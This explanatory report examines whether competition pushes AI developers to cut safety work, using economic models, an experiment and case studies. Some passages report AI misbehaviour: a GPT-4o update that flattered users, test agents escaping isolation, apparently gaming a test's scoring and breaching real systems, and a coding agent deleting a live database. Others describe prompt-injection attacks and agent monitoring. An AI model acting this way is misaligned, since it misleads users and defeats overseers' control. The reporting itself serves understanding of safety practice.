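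Trust is enough here because a company whose rival is careful does better by being careful too. Trust would not be enough in the example from Han and colleagues' model, where a company facing a safe rival earns 0.75 by being unsafe and only 0.5 by being safe. Someone would first have to reduce the gain from being unsafe.

Some executives' statements suggest that a pause would be easier if competitors trusted each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to make such an agreement enforceable.

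The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that each improve their technology until they stop for good. Each improvement adds to the danger, and a company that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has built. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop if its rival made no further progress. A company can stop first because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

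If each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster is certain, because whichever stopped first would be behind for too long. They always race if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. With moderate trust, faster news can do harm at first. A company that would otherwise have stopped immediately may wait for its rival to go first, because it now loses little by waiting.

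### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which the two companies can slow down, pause and restart at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. The companies can keep pace with safety research or race at their top speed of 1.

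A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. If both race instead of keeping pace, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). If the rival is certain to race anyway, a company that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g) × α. Whether they race depends on how the danger, measured as a rate of disaster over time, compares with these two amounts. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the possible outcomes are:

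| Danger from racing | What the companies can settle into |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or keeping pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

These outcomes apply when the companies start level with each other and with safety research. If they start far ahead of safety research, they may race even when the danger is high. In the middle range, both companies would usually prefer to keep pace, but neither can make this happen alone. In one example, the danger is 0.9 and one company starts slightly ahead. If its rival never slows down, the leading company earns about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing from the start.

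In this model, information about rivals helps safety, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company that develops in secret can build a lead before its rival responds, and if that delay is long enough, companies can stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. The models disagree because Armstrong and colleagues' teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while these companies can also use it to check that a rival is holding back and to race if it isn't. These companies also choose repeatedly, which seems closer to how AI developers behave, so the case for openness is probably stronger, at least among a few companies that all fear the same disaster.

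This kind of restraint works because a disaster would end both companies' profits. They race when the danger to themselves is low enough, even if other people would suffer badly. The companies also can't choose how much safety research gets done and can only wait for it.

### Chip prices and market structure

Companies' budgets also affect how much they spend on safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model companies that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In their model, when companies are equally matched, higher compute prices make the race safer only if performance improves faster than safety as companies spend more. If safety improves faster, higher prices make the race more dangerous.

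Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as a government wants. But subsidising a company that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its rival often makes the race more dangerous. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this may happen when the subsidised company is slightly behind. The subsidy narrows the leader's lead, so the leader has to give up some safety to stay in front.

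According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, shows that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more companies moves some of those resources towards speed. This result depends on the total being fixed, whereas in Gan's own model each new company brings its own compute. Real AI companies are somewhere in between, since a new one attracts some new investors but also competes for the same chips and engineers.

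### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points:

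| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time and then won or tied had a 30% chance of a setback.

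| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Average points if both always choose Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe therefore did slightly better, so that version hardly tests a conflict between speed and safety. In the 90% group, always choosing Unsafe was a terrible strategy, but choosing it once could work well against a rival who always chose Safe. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the race with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points.

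Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected a player's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. Some of this difference may be due to who took part, because the groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. About 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

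The clearest pattern was players copying each other. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others from the start.

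The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without adjusting for each player's first-round choice. After both chose Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

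Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition reduced safety. To measure that, the researchers would need a comparison group in which people raced against the clock or developed a product alone.

The experiment's small stakes limit how far its results apply to companies. Players could lose a few pounds, not a job or a business, and an Unsafe choice could never injure a stranger. Players also saw exactly what their rival had chosen after each round, while a company can often only guess how thoroughly a rival has tested its model. The experiment does suggest that people may become reckless in response to a reckless competitor, even if they have no special taste for risk. It can't show how strongly a company's managers would react once lawyers, safety staff and customers had a say.

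### What changes for ordinary products?

Companies making most AI products are not in a single race with a prize for the winner. Three assumptions matter most for game characters, search answers and personal assistants.

A company has less reason to be careful when other people bear the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a month of testing would remove a 2% chance of a fault that would cause $1 billion of harm. The testing would prevent an expected $20 million of harm. If the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, through refunds and lawsuits, the testing would save it an expected $4 million.

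If the company had no rival, most customers would wait, and a month's delay might cost it $3 million, so it would run the test. If a rival were about to launch and the delay would cost $10 million in lost customers, the company would skip it. Competition causes the company to skip the test in this example, but only because the company pays for so little of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would run the test even with a rival about to launch.

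**Can buyers see the danger?** Han and colleagues include a chance that people discover a product is unsafe and refuse to use it, so the company sells nothing that round. With no chance of discovery, their payoffs match the points in the experiment, and being unsafe earns more each round whatever the rival does. If we leave out the final prize and the setbacks, their formulas show that when the chance of discovery is above about 58%, being safe earns more whether the rival is safe or unsafe. This is partly because a careful company picks up the customers that a careless one loses.

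Competition for customers gives companies a stronger reason to fix faults that people notice than faults they don't, and AI products differ a great deal in how noticeable their faults are. Players notice immediately if a game character swears at them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never learn that the answer was wrong, and someone choosing an assistant can't easily test whether a hidden instruction in an email would make it reveal their bank details.

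All of Armstrong and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that precautions slow a team down, and in Han and colleagues' model, careless companies are always faster. Some safety work does delay a product. For example, outside testers need time with a finished model before its release. But an assistant that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell, and a company can build some protections while it is still developing the rest of the product. Cutting this work might save no time and could reduce sales. Pressure from rivals is therefore most likely to weaken checks that delay a launch and mainly protect people other than the buyer, such as tests of whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

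## Have companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

Since Google rushed out Bard in 2023, leaks, lawsuits and rewritten policies have led to many more accusations that AI developers cut safety work to keep up with rivals. Each accusation must meet the same three conditions as the one against Google: the company lowered a standard, it did so because of competition, and there is good reason to think it would otherwise have kept the standard. A case counts as shown if public evidence supports all three conditions, likely if one of them depends on a reasonable inference, and unproven if the evidence for any of them is thin.

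### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, a written procedure for checking whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the checks into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

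An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week was enough for the tests because the team had rehearsed them and had human evaluators ready in several cities. Company leaders had also agreed to release an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. But he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", and said the team had told itself afterwards not to do it again. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

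The framework set no minimum number of days, so OpenAI broke no written rule. Still, the team member's regret suggests that the process fell short of what the staff running it considered normal. Competition likely shortened the testing. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google and draw attention away from it. This isn't certain, because the evidence of motive comes from unnamed people and OpenAI maintains that it completed the tests.

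The public also had to wait for the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had previously allowed months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, and that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

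OpenAI said it could work faster because it had automated many of its tests. When Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

Automation could reasonably explain some of the change. If software can run overnight a test that once took people two weeks, the company can spend fewer days without testing less. OpenAI also spent part of the six months making GPT-4 safer, so using the full six months as the baseline overstates the drop in testing time. But some problems take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work, so a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

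The reports connect the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. This is plausible, though none of them includes an internal message that gives a rival's launch as the reason. Competition likely reduced the time for testing, but it is unclear how much protection was lost.

More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, surveyed developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked for the longest period of continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", although they could also have chosen more than three or more than five weeks.

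| Models | Reported time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, released 2023 | Six months | Testing before release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Tests under the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI's latest models, April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Staff and outside testers |
| Two companies' models, 2026 survey | More than two weeks | Longest access for any one outside evaluator |

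The rows measure different things, so they don't show that testing times recovered after 2025. The survey covered the evaluator with the most time, and others may have had much less. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff. Testing at that stage comes too late if a model is dangerous inside the company, for example because it can sabotage research.

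### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on important new models. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product manager, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model but considered the release experimental, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Anyone with a free Gemini account could already use it. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a similar promise made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept its commitments.

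Doshi also said that Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. Without that pressure, Google would probably have finished the document before such a wide release. The delay was a fairly mild shortcut, because readers went without the document for only three weeks and Google says it had already done the tests.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. OpenAI had more capable models at the time, so this reasoning was at least consistent. A month later, it published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page. No public evidence shows that competition with rivals played a part in the decision.

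xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and one called it reckless. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but it had published no such report for Grok 3 either, so it was following its usual practice. It may have been rushing to match its rivals, or it may simply have cared less about the document than they did. This case is also unproven.

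Since then, developers have had less choice about publishing. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the leading companies now usually publish their model cards on launch day. The companies still control much of what goes into the cards. Both OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include from outside evaluators. Google also acknowledged that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and did not mention them in the model card.

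### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

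A sensible argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when the same ability is available elsewhere. Suppose a rival's free model already gives anyone detailed help with a type of cyberattack. If OpenAI's model refuses the same requests, attackers can use the rival's model, and the refusals mostly inconvenience security researchers who need that help for honest reasons.

This argument is weaker when the rival has few users or its model is harder to use. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and removing a safeguard from it could give many more people access to a dangerous ability. The clause could also cause lower requirements to spread, because if one company lowers its requirements in response to a careless rival, a third company with a similar clause can cite both. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far this could go, but only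 OpenAI decides whether it has kept that promise.

The earlier framework had no such clause, and the clause would serve no purpose if OpenAI had no rivals. This shows that competition weakened a written commitment. OpenAI has not announced ever using the clause, so we don't know whether any product became less safe as a result.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise from the 2023 original. The company had said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures they required. It now promises to delay development only if it thinks both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

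Anthropic publicly gave competition as one of its reasons. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Its other reasons were that it had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that it thought one company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures without government help.

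Competition appears in both the new wording and the explanation for it, so its influence is shown in this case too. Anthropic might have revised its thresholds for the other reasons even without rivals, but those reasons don't explain why its duty to delay now depends on its position in the race.

It is harder to say whether the change makes the world less safe. Gan's model partly supports Anthropic, because in it a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. But a pledge to pause is most useful when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. If rivals believe Anthropic would stop, they may be more willing to stop too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A promise that lapses once rivals catch up gives them much less reassurance.

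Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid long pauses. Its draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. thezvi thinks the later, public version plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that outsiders can examine. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the first report's section on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

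In November, METR published a second study, based on internal data and staff interviews, concluding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they might show other developers how to go faster. Rivalry can therefore limit what a company discloses even when it has invited outsiders in. Anthropic had never published such details before, so withholding them was not a cut in safety work.

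Other developers have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions that depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the finding as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them.

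### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It called bad business plans brilliant and sometimes agreed with people's delusions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

In two public explanations, OpenAI traced the problem to a new training reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened another one that had limited flattery. OpenAI already had written guidelines against sycophancy in its models, but it did not test for it before launches. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

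Here, OpenAI overrode a warning from its own testers and released a model that broke the company's guidelines. The New York Times reported that people in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT the next day, which gave OpenAI a clear commercial motive to release the update. But no published document shows that OpenAI released it in response to a rival, and a company with no competitors might also want people to use its product more. Users' own preferences explain the decision better than competition does.

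The evidence about rivals comes from later that year. In October 2025, according to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He also said that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by year-end. When Sam Altman declared his "code red" over Gemini that December, he called for better use of "user signals", according to The Wall Street Journal. The flattering update had relied on similar signals. These messages show that competition gave OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT more appealing, but they don't show that the company removed any protection to do so.

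Families have since sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who had confided in ChatGPT. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. They argue that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google and later weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

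Raine died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Google now faces wrongful-death claims too. The companies dispute the allegations. The lawsuits are useful for learning whether rivalry led companies to cut safety work, mainly because courts can order them to hand over internal messages about launch dates and testing.

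### Security holes in assistants and AI browsers

Companies released AI browsers and assistants that attackers could still manipulate with hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In June 2025, security researchers disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Two months later, researchers at Brave reported that Perplexity's browser, Comet, would follow instructions hidden on a web page and could be made to access the user's email account. Perplexity released a fix, which Brave considered incomplete. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had an interest in finding the flaw, but it described the attack in enough detail for others to check.

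OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, that October. The company's head of security acknowledged at the time that prompt injection was unsolved, and outside researchers demonstrated attacks within days. In December, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

Some companies have held products back. Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots, for most of a year after security researchers criticised it in 2024. Anthropic limited the first release of its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 because, in its tests, new defences had reduced the success rate of attacks only from 23.6% to 11.2%.

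There is no proof that competition caused the weak security of the products that went ahead. Their security standard was low from the start, since their developers had never promised to wait until prompt injection was solved. If OpenAI is right, such a promise would have meant never releasing them. OpenClaw began as one programmer's free project with no market share to defend, yet it also had serious security problems in early 2026, including add-ons that contained malicious software.

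Competition may have had more influence on how much these products could do at launch. A cautious company could have let its browser read only public pages for six months before giving it access to email or bank accounts. That would have reduced the possible damage without requiring a perfect defence, but also removed much of what made the product different from an ordinary chatbot. No published record shows whether any of the companies considered this and rejected it because of a rival.

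### Why test agents reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

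Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, which it said it had misconfigured. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, some of the year's breaches had gone unnoticed for months. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

Misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach the internet, but not why nobody noticed the faulty setup. A team might miss it because managers wanted results before a launch. A team working at a normal pace might also miss it if they assumed the isolation worked when they designed their checks. To tell which happened, investigators would need evidence of a skipped review, a warning that managers ignored, or a deadline tied to a rival's release. The public accounts contain none of these, so they don't prove that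 haste caused the incidents.

OpenAI knew about this kind of risk. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, due before June, it wrote that internal use of models with strong hacking abilities was "a meaningful surface to consider" and that it was therefore speeding up its work on safeguards. It also said that a monitoring system covered all "standard internal coding agent deployments", which would not necessarily include agents in a hacking test. The safeguards evidently had not caught up with the models by July. Companies may be moving too fast for their safety work, but a simpler explanation is that engineers underestimated what the agents could do.

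The number of agents makes such mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A company that deploys agents faster than it builds such systems takes a risk even if every employee follows the rules. Rivalry is one reason to deploy agents that quickly, and saving staff time is another.

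OpenAI later paused some training because of the Hugging Face attack, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The pause shows that OpenAI could slow down once it recognised the danger, but it does little to explain what happened before July.

### Safety's share of compute

Companies rarely publish how much they spend on safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gave no figure in its draft prospectus but acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled staff.

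Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a partial answer. The company found that in one week, from 13 to 20 July, 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. This included work on making models follow human intentions, studying how they work internally, and testing them. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%.

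Soni reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability research. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses very few chips, so safety's share of staff or salaries might be much higher than 6%.

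These figures cover only the company's research. Training, research and internal use took roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety would get about 4% of the total, close to the 5% that Gan assumes. This estimate is rough because the periods and categories don't match exactly.

Data from one week can't show whether competition has reduced safety's share of research compute, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Even a falling share would not necessarily mean less safety work. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold in a year. If safety's share had halved in that year, say from 12% to 6%, spending on compute for safety would still have grown to about two and a half times its earlier level.

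In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned that month, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to the Sun Journal.

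If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke a specific promise. Leike's complaint suggests that commercial work took priority, but competition's role is unproven. The chips might have gone to serving ChatGPT's existing customers, to research OpenAI would have done anyway, or to staying ahead of Google.

### How outsiders grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, judging it against a fixed standard rather than the other companies. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas.

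| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not included | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, but the lower grades don't prove that those four companies' practices got worse. The institute added two indicators for the new edition, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and the experts could weight each indicator as they liked. xAI answered the survey for previous editions but not this one, so its grade may partly reflect its lack of a response.

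The institute isn't neutral either. One indicator rewards companies that endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. Mistral told AFP that the method doesn't suit developers of models that anyone can download, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection is partly fair, because a company can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

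The three companies with the best models also received the three highest grades. This roughly fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which trailing companies cut safety to catch up. But the leaders also have more money, larger safety teams and more attention from governments. They answered the survey, while four of the five lowest-ranked companies did not. The grades measure how careful each company appears from the outside, and are not enough to separate the effect of competition from these other differences.

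## What keeps companies careful despite competition?

Customers tend to reward safety when they would suffer the harm themselves and can tell a safe product from a dangerous one before paying. If the harm falls on other people, or customers can't tell the products apart, a careful company has higher costs and gets little in return. Vehicle-emissions testing and civil aviation show how well this principle works and where it needs correcting.

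### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, private garages, petrol stations and dealers carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass to stay on the road. Drivers want their cars to pass, and if a dirty car gets through, other people breathe most of the pollution. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less.

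Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates. One more rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. That sounds tiny, but only about 7% of cars failed:

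0.07 ÷ 7 = 0.01

One more rival nearby led mechanics to pass about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was larger for cars whose results they could manipulate most easily, by erasing fault codes from the car's computer before the test.

To check whether busy areas simply had cleaner cars or better mechanics, the researchers looked at 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars. These facilities had no customers to lose, and they weren't more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages.

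Garages had good reason to please drivers. Someone whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to become lenient when they faced competition. New York enforced its rules, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits and revoking 66 licences in 2010, but competition still weakened the tests.

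AI developers sometimes have customers like these drivers. Users liked the flattering GPT-4o update, and some would prefer a model that refused fewer dangerous requests.

### Why competing airlines stay safe

A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and nobody can hide it. But passengers can't inspect an engine before they buy a ticket, and they can learn little from an airline's record about how safe their next flight will be, because fatal crashes are so rare. Aviation therefore fits only half of the principle.

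Governments provide much of the remaining pressure on companies to be careful. A regulator must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and a United Nations agency sets minimum standards that countries apply to their airlines. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, so every airline can learn from one company's mistake. American airlines competed much harder after the government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978, yet their fatal accident rate continued to fall.

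Customers alone would probably not have achieved this. In 1988, the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman estimated that a fatal crash reduced the value of an American airline's shares by about 1% on average, far less than the total harm the crash caused.

Shared standards can also fail, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing developed the plane to compete with a new Airbus model, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the approval work. Regulators then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing estimated its losses at about $20 billion. Visible harm can be very expensive for a company,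 but Boeing incurred these losses only after people had died.

### Does safety sell AI?

The principle gives different answers for different faults in AI products:

| Fault | Who suffers most | Can a buyer spot it beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent deletes a company's data | The buyer | Often, in a trial |
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak email | The buyer | Rarely |
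| A model helps a criminal attack a hospital | Other people | Rarely |
| A developer loses control of its agents | Potentially everyone | No |

Competition should work best against faults like the one in the first row. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a trial, and the customer described this publicly. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

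Businesses, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue, have strong reasons to want a model that follows their instructions. If Claude misbehaves inside a bank's app, the bank may lose customers too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, he writes. He says only that there is "sometimes" a similar effect with customers, and gives no figures.

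There is little independent evidence that customers pay for safety. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that only 11% had changed model suppliers in the previous year. Those who did mostly wanted better performance. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 also seems to have been due more to the quality of its models than to their safety. Data retention, which thezvi lists among the problems with Claude Fable, is a partial exception. A company can read the data terms before it buys, and its own secrets are at risk, so both conditions hold.

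Customers occasionally react to harm that would fall on others. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped using its products. Claude's app then rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. But the dispute was in the news for days, and most safety work gets no such publicity.

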